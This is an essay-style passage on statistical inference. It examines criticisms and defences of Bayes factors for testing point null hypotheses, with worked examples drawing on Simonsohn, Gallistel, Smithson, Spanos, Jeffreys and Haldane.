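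Simonsohn (2019), in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, extended the criticism of default Bayes factors to Bayes factors in general. In his example, an economist named Milton predicts that a $4 rise in the minimum wage will raise unemployment by between 1% and 10%. It rises by 1%, which Milton counts as support for his theory, but a Bayesian colleague tells him that the Bayes factor supports the null. The Bayes factor averages over all the effects Milton predicted, and a 1% rise would be very unlikely if the true effect were 5%, 7% or 10%. Simonsohn objects that this means rejecting a theory after observing what it predicted.

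He also complains that the alternative is often a stand-in for the theory. Suppose nobody has yet tested whether an arbitrary number shown beforehand, an "anchor", changes people's guesses about the length of rivers. A researcher uses 0.8, the average effect in studies of door heights, as the alternative, finds an effect of 0.24 with p < .0001, and has to accept the null. He argues that the study has falsified only the assumption that anchors affect guesses about rivers as much as guesses about doors.

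### What the replies settle

The standard reply is that a vague theory deserves its penalty, and Milton's case supports this once we assume a standard error for the 1% rise, which Simonsohn does not report. If the standard error is 0.5 points, a uniform prior from 1% to 10% gives BF01 = 1.9, which slightly favours the null. Had Milton predicted 1% to 2%, the same data would favour his theory over the null by 4.4 to 1. The wider prediction does worse because it puts eight-ninths of its probability on rises above 2%, and a rival who had predicted a small effect would deserve more credit. If the standard error is 0.2 points, the data favour even the wider prediction over the null by about 7,500 to 1.

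With a standard error of 0.2, a prediction of anything from −50% to +50% beats the null by more than 1,300 to 1, so Simonsohn is wrong that it would always come out false. Similarly, in the river example, a normal alternative centred on zero with a scale of 0.8 would favour an effect by at least 140 to 1 for p < .0001. The researcher ends up with the null only by choosing an alternative concentrated tightly around 0.8, which is an odd way to represent a guess based on doors.

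Bayesians have a different answer to the charge of prejudice. Morey (2015), in *All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)*, argues that any sensible measure of evidence will make small effects look null while the sample is small. He sets four requirements. No data should mean no evidence. An observed effect of exactly zero should support the null more as the sample grows, and no other result should support it more. Any fixed nonzero observed effect should eventually give overwhelming evidence against the null. Nearly equal observed effects should give nearly equal evidence. As the sample grows, an observed effect just above zero must therefore support the null at first, almost as much as an observed zero does, and later count against it. The previous section's column for an effect of 0.1 shows this pattern.

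The argument is sound, but it does not answer Simonsohn's simulation, where the effect shrinks as the sample grows. Morey's more practical advice is a better response. The default prior belongs to a family with an adjustable scale, and someone looking for a small effect should adjust it. *Data Colada*'s complaint is that most people don't. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* makes much the same complaint from the Bayesian side, that users don't turn what they know into priors or check how their defaults behave.

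In the Facebook example, Simonsohn is right to criticise the Bayes factor of 35 to 1, which compares zero with effects that nobody would expect from a few photographs in a news feed. But his preferred reading, that p = .02 settles the matter against zero, is also too strong, because with z at about 2.3, no normal alternative centred on zero can give a Bayes factor of more than about 4 to 1 against the null.

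Theory can also justify a one-sided alternative. Suppose a researcher had good reason, before seeing the 985 trials, to expect a rate between 0.50 and 0.55. The data would then favour a uniform prior on that range over the null by about 5 to 1, twice the odds for the two-sided range. The reason has to come before the data, because anyone can choose a range that fits 0.532 afterwards.

### Gallistel's remedy

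Theories often predict only that there will be some effect. For these cases, Gallistel (2009), in *The Importance of Proving the Null*, proposes that researchers stop looking for the one correct alternative and compute the odds for all of them. C. R. Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, wants to defend null hypotheses, which he thinks are often the most interesting ones in a field. He dislikes noncommittal alternatives because "vague hypotheses can only be vaguely right". His procedure for comparing two groups is as follows.

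1. Choose a statistical model for the measurements, such as a normal distribution.
2. Use the control group to work out where the mean of the experimental group should lie if there is no effect. This is the null's prior, and it has some width because the control group is itself a sample.
3. Set an upper limit on how large the effect could be, and spread probability evenly from zero to that limit.
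4. Combine this spread with the uncertainty about the control mean. The result is the alternative's prior.
5. Average the likelihood of the experimental data over each prior, and divide to get the Bayes factor.
6. Repeat with other upper limits, down towards zero, and plot the odds against the limit.

Instead of reporting a single number, Gallistel plots the odds in favour of the null against the limit on the size of effect the alternative allows. As the limit approaches zero, the alternative turns into the null, so the odds must approach 1. If they approach it from above, no range of effects, however small, does better than the null, and Gallistel calls the null "unbeatable". If the odds dip only slightly below 1, he still prefers the null for its precision and simplicity. He rejects it only when some plausible limit gives substantial odds against it.

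His main illustration is a set of conditioning experiments by D. A. Gottlieb, in which animals learn that a signal, such as a tone, is followed by an outcome, such as food. Most theories of learning treat the trial, one pairing of signal and outcome, as the unit of experience, but Gottlieb tested the hypothesis that the number of trials makes no difference when total training time stays the same. In his fourth experiment, six animals had eight trials per quarter of a session, and eight animals had one trial per quarter. He recorded the quarter session in which each animal began to respond to the signal.

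If only the number of trials matters, the animals with fewer trials should take eight times as many quarter sessions to learn. The data favoured the null over that prediction by 216 to 1. Gallistel then tried a looser alternative, in which fewer trials delay learning by anything from 0 to 120 quarter sessions. (The control mean might be as high as 15, and eight times 15 is 120.) The data favoured the null by 32 to 1. When he lowered the upper limit, the odds for the null shrank but stayed above 1 however low he set it. Even with the limit at the smallest difference that a significance test could have detected, the odds were slightly better than 2 to 1.

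The 216 to 1 is strong evidence against the theory that only trials count, but the evidence for no effect at all is much weaker. When Gallistel set the limit from the spread of the observations, the odds fell to 2.2 to 1, and two conventional priors gave 2.1 and 2.8. He writes that Gottlieb's results strongly support the null, but that strength comes from including delays of 50 or 100 quarter sessions among the possibilities. With 14 animals and a standard deviation of 6.3, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.4 quarter sessions, so the experiment could not distinguish no delay from a delay of two or three.

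"Unbeatable" is an unfortunate word because it describes the shape of the curve, which depends on where the result fell, regardless of the study's size. When the alternative allows effects in one direction only, the null is unbeatable whenever the observed effect is zero or in the wrong direction. If the null is true, this happens half the time, whether there are ten observations or ten thousand. For Lovric's two-sided normal alternatives, the null is unbeatable when |z| is at most 1, which happens 68% of the time if the null is true and 62% of the time if the real effect is half a standard error.

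*Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless*, a hostile blog post, discusses a case of this kind. Two groups of 30 people differ by 0.05 standard deviations, and the confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.45. The default BF01 is about 3.7, and no normal alternative centred on zero would predict the data better than the null. The post's title goes too far, because 3.7 is a meaningful comparison of the null with the default alternative. But it does not show that the groups are the same, since a difference of 0.4 standard deviations remains plausible.

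The method does distinguish between the hypotheses when the data are good. Gallistel also reanalysed experiments by Turk-Browne, Jungé and Scholl, who showed people a stream of shapes in two colours and told them to attend to one colour. Some shapes always appeared in the same order, and a later test measured whether people recognised these sequences, where guessing would be right half the time. For the ignored colour, three of the four experiments gave odds of 17, 17 and 13 to 1 for chance performance over an alternative that allowed any rate above chance, and the null was unbeatable in each. For the attended colour in the first experiment, the odds were 8 to 1 against chance, rising to 28 to 1 when he lowered the alternative's upper limit from 1 to 0.6.

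With 524 successes, BF01 falls from 3.34 as the range around one half narrows, crosses 1 when the range is about 0.35 to 0.65, and reaches a minimum near 0.38 before rising back to 1. The data therefore favour some alternatives over the null, but no symmetrical range by more than about 2.6 to 1. Gallistel doesn't say how strong the odds against the null must be before we should give it up, but he endorses a scale on which odds below 3 to 1 are weak, so he would probably keep θ = 0.5. A researcher who expected a small bias all along could reasonably decline to keep it. But neither should search the curve for its lowest point and report that range as if it had been the hypothesis from the start.

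## When the null beats a vague rival but loses to nearby values

Gallistel's alternatives were ranges of effects. An alternative can also be a single value, as exact as the null itself. Smithson, in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, tests θ = 0.5 against rivals of this kind, using the 524 successes in 985 trials. With one value on each side there is nothing to average, so the Bayes factor is one likelihood divided by the other:

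BF01 = 0.5^985 ÷ (θ^524 × (1 − θ)^461),

where θ is the rival rate.

| Rival rate | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 27 |
| 0.49 | 4.3 |
| 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 0.532 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.57 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 1,530 |

The data favour every rate from just above 0.5 up to about 0.564 over a rate of exactly 0.5. They favour rates between about 0.510 and 0.553 by more than 3 to 1, and the observed rate of 0.532 by about 7.5 to 1. Yet BF01 against the uniform alternative is 3.344, which favours 0.5. Smithson calls a result a Lindley case when the data favour the null over a vague alternative by at least some chosen factor q, here 3, and also favour certain exact values over the null by at least q. The name recalls the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a Bayes factor conflicts with a p-value, but here both results are Bayes factors.

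We can reconcile the two results by splitting the uniform prior into two parts. Rates between 0.5 and 0.564 predicted the data better than the null did, by about 4.5 to 1 on average, but the prior puts only 6.4% of its probability on them. The other 93.6% is on rates that predicted the data worse than the null, most of them far worse. As a fraction of the null's likelihood, the better rates contribute 0.064 × 4.5, or about 0.29, to the average likelihood under the uniform prior, and the worse rates add about 0.01. The total is 0.30, so BF01 is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3.

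The rate of 0.532 beats the null by 7.5 to 1 and the null beats the vague alternative by 3.3 to 1, so 0.532 beats the vague alternative by 25 to 1. BF01 compares only the null with the vague alternative. Smithson warns more generally that a large Bayes factor can come from comparing two hypotheses that both predicted the data poorly, when a much better one was left out.

### The general case

The same thing happens with averages. Take the normal-mean test again, with a prior scale of τ = 1. Write m for the sample mean. The Bayes factor for zero against one exact rival θ is

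BF01 = exp(−n × (m² − (m − θ)²)/2).

The rival beats the null whenever it is closer to m than zero is, which is true of every value between 0 and 2m. Its advantage is largest at θ = m, where BF01 is exp(−z²/2) because z² equals n × m². So some value beats the null by a factor of at least q whenever z² is at least 2 ln q. For q = 3, the sample mean must be at least 1.48 standard errors from zero, and for q = 10, at least 2.15.

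A Lindley case also requires the null to beat the vague alternative by q. The normal-mean formula turns this into an upper limit on z:

z² ≤ (1 + 1/n) × (ln(1 + n) − 2 ln q).

With 5,000 observations and q = 3, the upper limit is 2.51 standard errors, so every sample mean between 0.0210 and 0.0356 in absolute value is a Lindley case. At 0.0210, the null beats the vague alternative by 23.6 to 1 and loses to the best-fitting value by 3 to 1. At 0.0356, it beats the vague alternative by 3 to 1 and loses to the best-fitting value by 23.6 to 1. With that sample mean, every value between 0.0068 and 0.0643 beats the null by more than 3 to 1.

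The figures swap because the two sets of odds always multiply to about √n, which is 71 here. With 5,000 observations, the most balanced conflict is therefore about 8.4 to 1 on each side. For the same reason, a Lindley case at threshold q needs at least about q⁴ observations, which is about 80 for q = 3 and 10,000 for q = 10.

When the null is true, z follows a standard normal distribution, so the probability of a Lindley case is the area under the bell curve between the two limits.

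| Observations | Probability for q = 3 | Probability for q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.126 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.130 | almost 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.133 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.136 | 0.023 |
| no limit | 0.138 | 0.032 |

With the default Bayesian t tests that psychologists use, Smithson finds nearly the same probabilities (0.125 and 0.121 at 5,000 observations), so the problem does not depend on the normal prior. He calls the probabilities non-negligible, which is fair for q = 3, but for q = 10 they are small, and a study of ordinary size cannot produce such a case.

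Lindley cases are most frequent when the effect is small but real. With 5,000 observations and a true effect of 0.028 standard deviations, about 39% of studies would give one at q = 3. A true effect of 0.1 would almost never give one, because its z is typically about 7. If the true effect were drawn from the vague alternative's prior, about 1.2% of studies would give one. A Lindley case is about eleven times as probable under the null as under the vague alternative, and about three times as probable under an effect of 0.028 as under the null. Because a true null sometimes produces this conflict and a tiny effect often does, the conflict is not evidence that the Bayes factor has malfunctioned.

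### A mistake about larger samples

Smithson makes a stronger claim in the abstract and conclusions. He writes that for any threshold q and any sample mean, every sample beyond a certain size is a Lindley case, and that the evidence both for and against the null grows stronger as n increases. The second column of the table below checks the evidence for the null at his own sample mean of 0.0356.

| Observations | BF01 against the vague alternative | Odds for the best-fitting value over the null |
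|---|---|---|
| 800 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 556 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 310,000 |

The evidence against the null grows, as he says, but the evidence for it peaks at about 800 observations and then falls. By 10,000, the data favour the vague alternative by more than 5 to 1. A sample mean of 0.0356 is a Lindley case only between about 1,740 and 5,000 observations. Beyond that, both comparisons go against the null, so they no longer conflict.

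Smithson differentiates the width of the range of winning values, which does increase with n, but then wrongly asserts, without a derivation, that BF01 increases too. For a fixed mean other than zero, BF01 always eventually falls, as the earlier example of an effect of 0.1 showed. BF01 and the best-fitting value's lead over the null grow together only before BF01 peaks, when that lead is less than about 1.65 to 1, which is too small to call a conflict.

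His later derivation is correct because it holds z fixed, so the sample mean shrinks towards zero as n grows. The Bayes factor for the null then increases with n, while the best-fitting value's lead over the null stays the same. With z = 2, BF01 is 9.6 at 5,000 observations and 13.5 at 10,000, and the lead is 7.4 to 1 at both.

The Bayes factor for a normal mean is consistent, so a large enough sample will end any Lindley case caused by a real effect. If the effect is exactly zero, about 14% of studies will still be Lindley cases at q = 3, however large they are. Smithson concludes that a Bayes factor against a vague alternative becomes less useful as samples grow, which makes larger samples sound like the cause of the problem. He is right that small effects are still a problem in large samples, but that is because a sample of 5,000 is not large for an effect of 0.028, and more observations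 would solve it.

The mistake does not affect the rest of his argument, including the derivation of Lindley cases, their limits at 5,000 observations and their frequencies.

### Choosing the rival after seeing the data

A defender of the null can object that nobody proposed 0.532 before the trials, and that it became a rival because it was the result. Robert makes this reply to the econometrician Aris Spanos, who had used better-fitting values as an argument against Bayesian tests. A scientist tests a value such as 0.5 because a theory picked it out in advance. The values that fit better come from the sample and will change when the experiment is repeated. Robert finds it astounding that anyone treats their existence as an argument, since the best-fitting value almost never equals the true one.

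The likelihood ratio of the best-fitting value to the null is exp(z²/2), which is greater than 1 unless the sample mean falls exactly on the null value. Even a true null therefore loses to some other value in practically every study. If that were enough to discredit a hypothesis, an exact hypothesis could almost never survive the data.

The philosopher Ian Hacking once proposed a similar rule, that we should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival has much better support. The statistician George Barnard answered in 1972 that there is always such a rival, "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo on the blog Error Statistics, applies this to coin tosses. The hypothesis that heads had to come up on exactly the tosses where it did gives the observed sequence a probability of 1. For the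 985 trials, the likelihood ratio favouring such a hypothesis over an even chance would be 2^985, or about 10^296 to 1.

Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’*, argues that likelihood ratios compare only values of a parameter within one statistical model, which rules out Barnard's rival. In a model where every trial has the same success rate, "these trials had to succeed" is not a value of that rate. That seems right, and it cuts the largest possible lead over the null from 10^296 to 7.5. But it doesn't rule out 0.532, which is a value of θ in the model.

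Hacking himself later gave up the rule, and one of his reasons shows why the best-fitting value is a poor guide. Suppose we capture an enemy tank at random and its serial number is 2176, in a series that began at 1. This capture is most probable if exactly 2,176 tanks were made, because each additional tank would have made us less likely to catch this one, but hardly anyone would infer that we had captured the last tank made.

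Mayo's *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (Error Statistics, 2014) quotes an example from Richard Royall that shows the effect of choosing the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. We turn over the top card of a shuffled deck and find the ace of diamonds. This has probability 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so the card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured its own matching trick deck by the same ratio. Royall accepts this. He holds that the card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal one, and that anyone who remains unconvinced had good reason to think trick decks rare.

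A Bayes factor against a vague alternative removes the advantage of naming the card after seeing it, without relying on how plausible we find trick decks. Suppose the alternative is "some trick deck", with all 52 kinds equally probable. Averaged over those kinds, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds is 1/52, the same as for a normal deck, so BF01 is 1. If we put the card back, shuffle, and draw the ace of diamonds again, the Bayes factor favours "some trick deck" by 52 to 1, because the first draw has already ruled out every other kind of trick deck.

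The uniform prior on success rates imposes the same kind of penalty. The data favour a rate of 0.532 over this prior by 25 to 1, and that factor of 25 is roughly the penalty for not knowing the rate in advance. The penalty is right for a researcher who would have been equally ready to announce a rate of 0.1 or 0.9, but too large for one who expected any bias to be small, as the narrower ranges in the previous section showed.

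When the null is true, a rival value that a researcher fixes in advance will beat it by 3 to 1 or more in at most 6.9% of studies, wherever the rival lies. The best rival picked after seeing the data does so in 13.8%, because the researcher can then also choose which side of the null it lies on. Choosing afterwards therefore at least doubles the risk of misleading evidence against the null, but doesn't guarantee it as it does with the trick deck.

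That 13.8%, the limit in the table of Lindley cases, is also a significance level. The best-fitting value's lead over the null depends only on z, so checking whether any value beats the null by 3 to 1 is the same as running a two-sided significance test with a cutoff of p = 0.138. Similarly, when the null is true, the best-fitting value leads by 7.5 to 1 or more in about 4.5% of studies, which is the p-value of the 985 trials. The odds of 7.5 to 1 therefore add nothing to the p-value of 0.045 and are just as weak as evidence.

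A researcher who thinks the rate may be 0.532 can test it fairly against 0.5 by running new trials. A second batch of 985 would typically favour whichever of the two rates was true by about 7.5 to 1, and a batch of about 2,250 would typically favour it by 100 to 1. The first batch also counts in full as evidence if somebody had named the rate beforehand. If an earlier study had led researchers to predict 0.53, the 524 successes would favour that prediction over 0.5 by about 7.5 to 1, and the BF01 of 3.344 would be irrelevant.

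### An example from particle physics

Spanos continues to argue the other side in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2019), a set of lecture notes that uses an invented experiment by the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one fifth of certain particle collisions will be of type A, and 106,298 out of 527,135 are, a rate of about 0.2017. The p-value is 0.0027. Against a uniform alternative, BF01 is 8.1 in favour of the theory, but the data are 89 times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under 0.2. They are also more probable under every rate from just above 0.2 to about 0.2033 than under 0.2.

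Spanos rightly says that people who take the 8.1 as evidence for 0.2 against every other rate commit a "fallacy of acceptance". The uniform prior gives only about 0.4% of its probability to rates that fit these data, so the 8.1 mostly reflects how poorly the other rates fit.

Spanos's remedy is a measure called severity, which he developed with Mayo. For the claim that the rate exceeds some value, severity is the probability of a less extreme result than the observed one if the rate were equal to that value. The claim that the rate exceeds 0.2 has a severity of 0.999, and the claim that it exceeds 0.20095 has a severity of 0.90. The claim that it exceeds the best-fitting rate has a severity of only 0.5, so a researcher can't get a high severity just by choosing the value that best fits the data. Robert objects that 0.90 is as arbitrary a threshold as any cutoff for p, and that someone still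 has to decide whether a gap of 0.00095 matters. Spanos agrees that this is a question for physics. But severity gives a size for the discrepancy, which neither the Bayes factor of 8.1 nor the p-value does.

How to weigh the 8.1 against the 89 depends on what physicists had proposed before seeing the data. If a competing theory had predicted a rate of 0.2017, it would beat the first theory by 89 to 1. If nobody had a competing theory, the 89 comes from picking 0.2017 after seeing the data. A bell-shaped alternative centred on 0.2 could reach at most about 18 to 1 against the theory, and only with a scale of about 0.0016, which a physicist could find only by looking at the data. Without a rival theory, a physicist should be less confident in the first theory than the 8.1 alone would justify, but less worried than if a rival had predicted 0.2017.

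### What the comparison leaves out

Smithson concludes from Lindley cases that "point nulls are not 'provable' by Bayes factors". The frequency of these cases is a weak reason for that conclusion, because with 5,000 observations, about 86% of studies of a true null have no value that beats it by 3 to 1. The fact that some other value fits better is also a weak reason, because, as we saw with the objection about hindsight, this is true of almost every hypothesis and every data set.

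A better reason is that even the null's best results only weakly favour it over nearby values. Suppose the mean of 5,000 observations is exactly zero. No value fits the data better than the null, so this is as far from a Lindley case as a sample can be, and BF01 against the vague alternative is 71. But the same data favour zero over an effect of 0.02 by only 2.7 to 1, and over an effect of 0.01 by less than 1.3 to 1. Smithson proposes replacing the single point with a small range around it, which the researcher sets before collecting data.

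Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, adds the missing comparison with other values by separating the direction of the evidence from its strength. For the 985 trials, the evidence is in favour of θ = 0.5, since BF01 is above 1. He measures its strength by the posterior probability that the true value has no more evidence in its favour than the null has. Under the uniform prior, those values are the rates up to 0.5 and from about 0.564 upwards, and their probability is about 0.045. He would therefore call this very weak evidence for an even chance. His measure also helps with extremely wide priors, which make the Bayes factor favour the null whatever the data. For a sample mean five standard errors from the null, the strength of the evidence for the null falls towards the p-value, about 6 in 10 million, as the prior widens.

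The 0.045 depends on the assumption that the uniform prior describes everything we believed about the rate. That prior gives any exact value, including 0.5, a probability of zero. Even prior odds instead put half of the prior probability on θ = 0.5 itself. With those odds, the BF01 of 3.344 gives the null a posterior probability of 0.77, and all the rates between 0.5 and 0.564 together get about 0.22, although each of them predicted the data better than the null did. Whether the true rate is more likely to be 0.5 or one of its neighbours thus depends less on the 985 trials than on whether a single exact value deserved so much prior probability.

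## Whether an effect can be exactly zero

The posterior probability of 0.77 for a success rate of exactly one half depends on both the 985 trials and the prior probability of 0.5 given to that rate. With a prior below about 0.23, the same trials would give a posterior below 0.5, and with a prior of zero, the posterior would be zero whatever the data.

### Why a smooth prior excludes every exact value

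Under a uniform prior on success rates, the probability of a range equals its width. A rate between 0.49 and 0.51 has a prior probability of 0.02, and one between 0.4999 and 0.5001 has a prior probability of 0.0002. A single value has no width, so a rate of exactly 0.5 has a prior probability of zero. Any single value also has zero probability under any other continuous prior, such as a normal or a Cauchy.

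Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a factor that depends on the data, so a value with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero. The 985 trials raise the probability of the range from 0.4999 to 0.5001 more than threefold, to about 0.00067, but leave the probability of exactly 0.5 at zero. Even after a billion evenly split trials, when nearly all the posterior probability would lie within 0.00005 of 0.5, the probability of exactly 0.5 would still be zero.

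Kelter (2021), in *On the Measure-Theoretic Premises of Bayes Factor and Full Bayesian Significance Tests*, points out that this also undermines one definition of the Bayes factor. If the null has zero prior probability, its prior and posterior odds are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. We can avoid this by shrinking a small interval around the null, as *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) does for curve-fitting models. For the 985 trials, the posterior probability of a rate between 0.49 and 0.51 is 3.98 times its prior probability. For 0.499 to 0.501 the factor is 3.35, and as the interval shrinks to 0.5 the factor approaches 3.344, the Bayes factor for the exact null. Someone who gives exactly one half no prior probability can still interpret the Bayes factor this way, but cannot turn it into a posterior probability that the null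 is true.

### A lump of probability for simple laws

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that spreading probability evenly makes general laws almost impossible to confirm. Suppose a population has n members and we have examined m of them, all of which have some property. Following Laplace, we start by treating every possible number of members with the property, from 0 to n, as equally probable. The law that all n have it then starts with a probability of 1/(n + 1). Every count from 0 to m in the sample was also equally probable in advance, so our result had a probability of 1/(m + 1). If the law is true, this result is certain, so observing it multiplies the law's probability by m + 1, to (m + 1)/(n + 1).

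If we have seen 1,000 of a million feathered animals and all had beaks, Laplace's approach to induction gives a probability of 0.999 that the next one will have a beak, but only 0.001 that all million do. Jeffreys used the same example and complained that such a figure did not match "my state of belief or anybody else's" (quoted in Senn, 2015, *Double Jeopardy?*). Zabell (1989) notes that the formula for the second probability dates back to at least 1799, but that Broad's contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for Laplace's approach.

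Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the solution to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. Wrinch and Jeffreys gave the law itself a prior probability that does not shrink as the population grows. Call it k, and spread the rest evenly over the other possible proportions. After n confirming cases and no exceptions, BF01 is n + 1 and the law's posterior probability is

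k(n + 1) ÷ (kn + 1),

which approaches 1 however small k is. A law that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches an even chance after about 1,000 cases and 0.99 after about 99,000.

In Wagenmakers's blog post *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, observing 12 zombies, all hungry, favours the law that all zombies are hungry by 13 to 1 over a prior spread evenly across every possible proportion of hungry zombies. He argues that the even spread only looks neutral, because it gives every general law zero probability before any evidence is in. The argument is strong for laws about all members of a class, since "all" is an exact claim and scientists clearly do come to believe some such claims.

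Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, extended the idea to differences between two sets of measurements. He gave a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that two populations have exactly the same proportion of some property, and spread the other half over unequal proportions. He chose one half to express ignorance but allowed other values, so that a difference thought unlikely from the start would need stronger evidence. In 1983 Jeffreys told Lindley that he regarded this division of the prior as his main contribution to statistics.

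Etz and Wagenmakers found that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had published a prior of this kind, now called a spike-and-slab prior, in 1932, three years before Jeffreys's tests. His example was the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has 12 pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in about 11 cases out of 12, and they then separate in exactly half of the offspring. If they share a chromosome, they separate less often, at a rate anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Haldane supposed that the genes had separated in 160 of 400 seedlings. These data favour a shared chromosome by about 386 to 1, so the probability of a rate of exactly 0.5 falls from 0.917 to 0.028. Genetics gives a reason for the spike at exactly 0.5, and the number of chromosomes gives its prior probability.

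Most tests have no such count behind them. Stephen Senn, a medical statistician, objects that Jeffreys's half-and-half prior is far from neutral. It puts half the probability on the null value and spreads the other half evenly over all the values under the alternative, which makes the null value infinitely more probable than any other. In the running example, the posterior probability that the rate is one half or less is about 0.022 under the uniform prior, close to the one-sided p-value, but about 0.77 with half of the prior probability on exactly 0.5.

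Senn adds that the spike already includes a preference for the simpler hypothesis, so an analyst should not apply that preference again by keeping the null until its posterior probability falls below 0.05. The analyst should instead choose the model with the higher posterior probability. By that rule, an analyst who gave the value one half a prior probability of 0.5 should keep it after the 985 trials, while one who gave it 0.2 should reject it, because its posterior probability is then only about 0.46.

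### "Always different"

In 1991 the statistician John Tukey called it foolish to ask whether two treatments have different effects, because they always do, "in some decimal place". The psychologist Jacob Cohen wrote that a null hypothesis, taken literally, can be true only inside a computer simulation. In the blog post *I hate Bayes factors (when they're used for null hypothesis significance testing)*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he has no interest in rejecting such a hypothesis when he already knows he could reject it with enough data.

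Tukey's argument is strongest where a treatment can affect an outcome in many ways. A reading app takes up time, changes how children feel about books and replaces some other activity. Each of these could raise or lower test scores a little, and the gains and losses are very unlikely to cancel exactly. If Tukey is right about such treatments, a test of the exact null shows only whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference, and the null's posterior probability is assigned to a hypothesis we already knew was false.

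Defenders of exact nulls reply that some quantities could well be exactly zero. One reader of Gelman's post suggested that an electron and a positron might have exactly the same mass, that the speed of light might not depend at all on the motion of its source, and that energy might be perfectly conserved. Another described the point null as the claim that "there is a conservation or an invariance here". Performance can also be exactly at chance, as in Gallistel's examples, because people who have learned nothing about a pattern can only guess. In a comment on Senn's post, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun cites a "30C" homeopathic pill. Its maker has diluted the ingredient a hundredfold thirty times, which leaves none of it, so a trial against placebo compares two identical pills.

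The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of research. An exact zero is believable when nothing connects the supposed cause to the outcome, as with the pill, or when a theory forbids a difference. It is hard to believe when a treatment clearly has some effect and the question is its size. The claim that effects are "always different" is therefore too strong, but it fits much of education, psychology and medicine. A researcher comparing two teaching methods has no basis for a prior probability like Haldane's 11 out of 12, and even the usual one half is hard to justify.

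Wagenmakers, commenting as E.J. on Gelman's post, treats the dispute over whether an effect can be exactly zero as separate from the Bayes factor, which can compare any two models that make predictions. Anyone who dislikes a point null can replace it with a normal prior of tiny variance.

### A zero cause and a nonzero measurement

Gelman criticises the hypothesis of "zero effect and zero systematic error", which combines two claims. A cause may have exactly no effect even if the procedure for measuring it is slightly biased. Jeffreys, in *Theory of Probability*, distinguishes accidental errors, which shrink when we average many observations, from systematic errors, which "appear in every observation and persist in the mean".

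One of Jeffreys's examples is the discovery of argon. In the 1890s the physicist Lord Rayleigh repeatedly weighed the nitrogen that filled a container at a fixed temperature and pressure. Nitrogen from air weighed 2.31017 grams on average, and nitrogen from chemical compounds weighed 2.29947 grams, about half a percent less. All 12 measurements of nitrogen from air were above the overall average, and all 8 of nitrogen from compounds were below it. Jeffreys ran a rough test that used only this pattern and got odds of 3,978 to 1 against equal densities.

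Yet nitrogen does have the same density whatever its source. The samples from air also contained argon, a heavier gas that nobody had yet identified. It was therefore correct to reject the hypothesis that the contents of the two containers were equally dense. But using the same measurements to test whether nitrogen is the same everywhere would have led to rejecting a true null, and more weighings would only have strengthened the apparent evidence against it. Jeffreys remarks that such discrepancies sometimes lead to discoveries, but more often just show that the measurements are less accurate than they look.

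A much smaller flaw can have the same effect in a large study. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but some fault in the procedure adds 0.01 standard deviations to every measurement. As with the real effect of 0.01 discussed earlier, the data (with τ = 1) favour the null at first, but after about 215,000 observations they count against it by 100 to 1. The Bayes factor is working properly, because the average of the measurements isn't zero, but a researcher would be wrong to read the result as evidence that the treatment works.

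An analyst can include uncertainty about the procedure in both hypotheses. Suppose the bias could be positive or negative and has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.01. The null then predicts that the average measurement will settle near zero rather than exactly at zero. Even with unlimited data, BF01 cannot exceed about 100, the most that 10,000 observations could provide if the procedure were known to be perfect. Beyond a certain point, improving the procedure helps more than enlarging the sample.

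### Zero and its neighbours

Suppose there is no systematic error and the sample mean is exactly zero, as in the previous section's example of 5,000 observations. The data then favour zero over a specific rival effect δ by a factor of exp(nδ²/2), so odds of 10 to 1 require n = 2 ln(10)/δ², or about 4.6/δ². In practice the sample mean will vary, so the last column shows how many observations give a 95% chance of reaching 10 to 1 when the true effect is zero.

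| Rival effect (standard deviations) | Observations for 10 to 1, sample mean exactly zero | Observations for a 95% chance of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 461 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 189,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 million | 19 million |
| 0.0001 | 460 million | 1.9 billion |

Each extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many observations, so with any finite sample, some values close to zero will fit the data almost as well as zero does. For example, if a success rate of 0.5 means no effect, it would take about 115 million evenly split trials to favour 0.5 over 0.5001 by 10 to 1.

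A large posterior probability for exactly zero therefore depends partly on the prior. Suppose zero has a prior probability of one half, and the alternative spreads the other half over a normal distribution with τ = 1. Exactly zero then starts out about 1,250 times as probable as all the other effects within 0.001 of it combined. After 10,000 observations with a sample mean of zero, it is still about 1,250 times as probable. The data can rule out effects of 0.1 or 0.5, but the preference for zero over 0.0005 comes from the prior.

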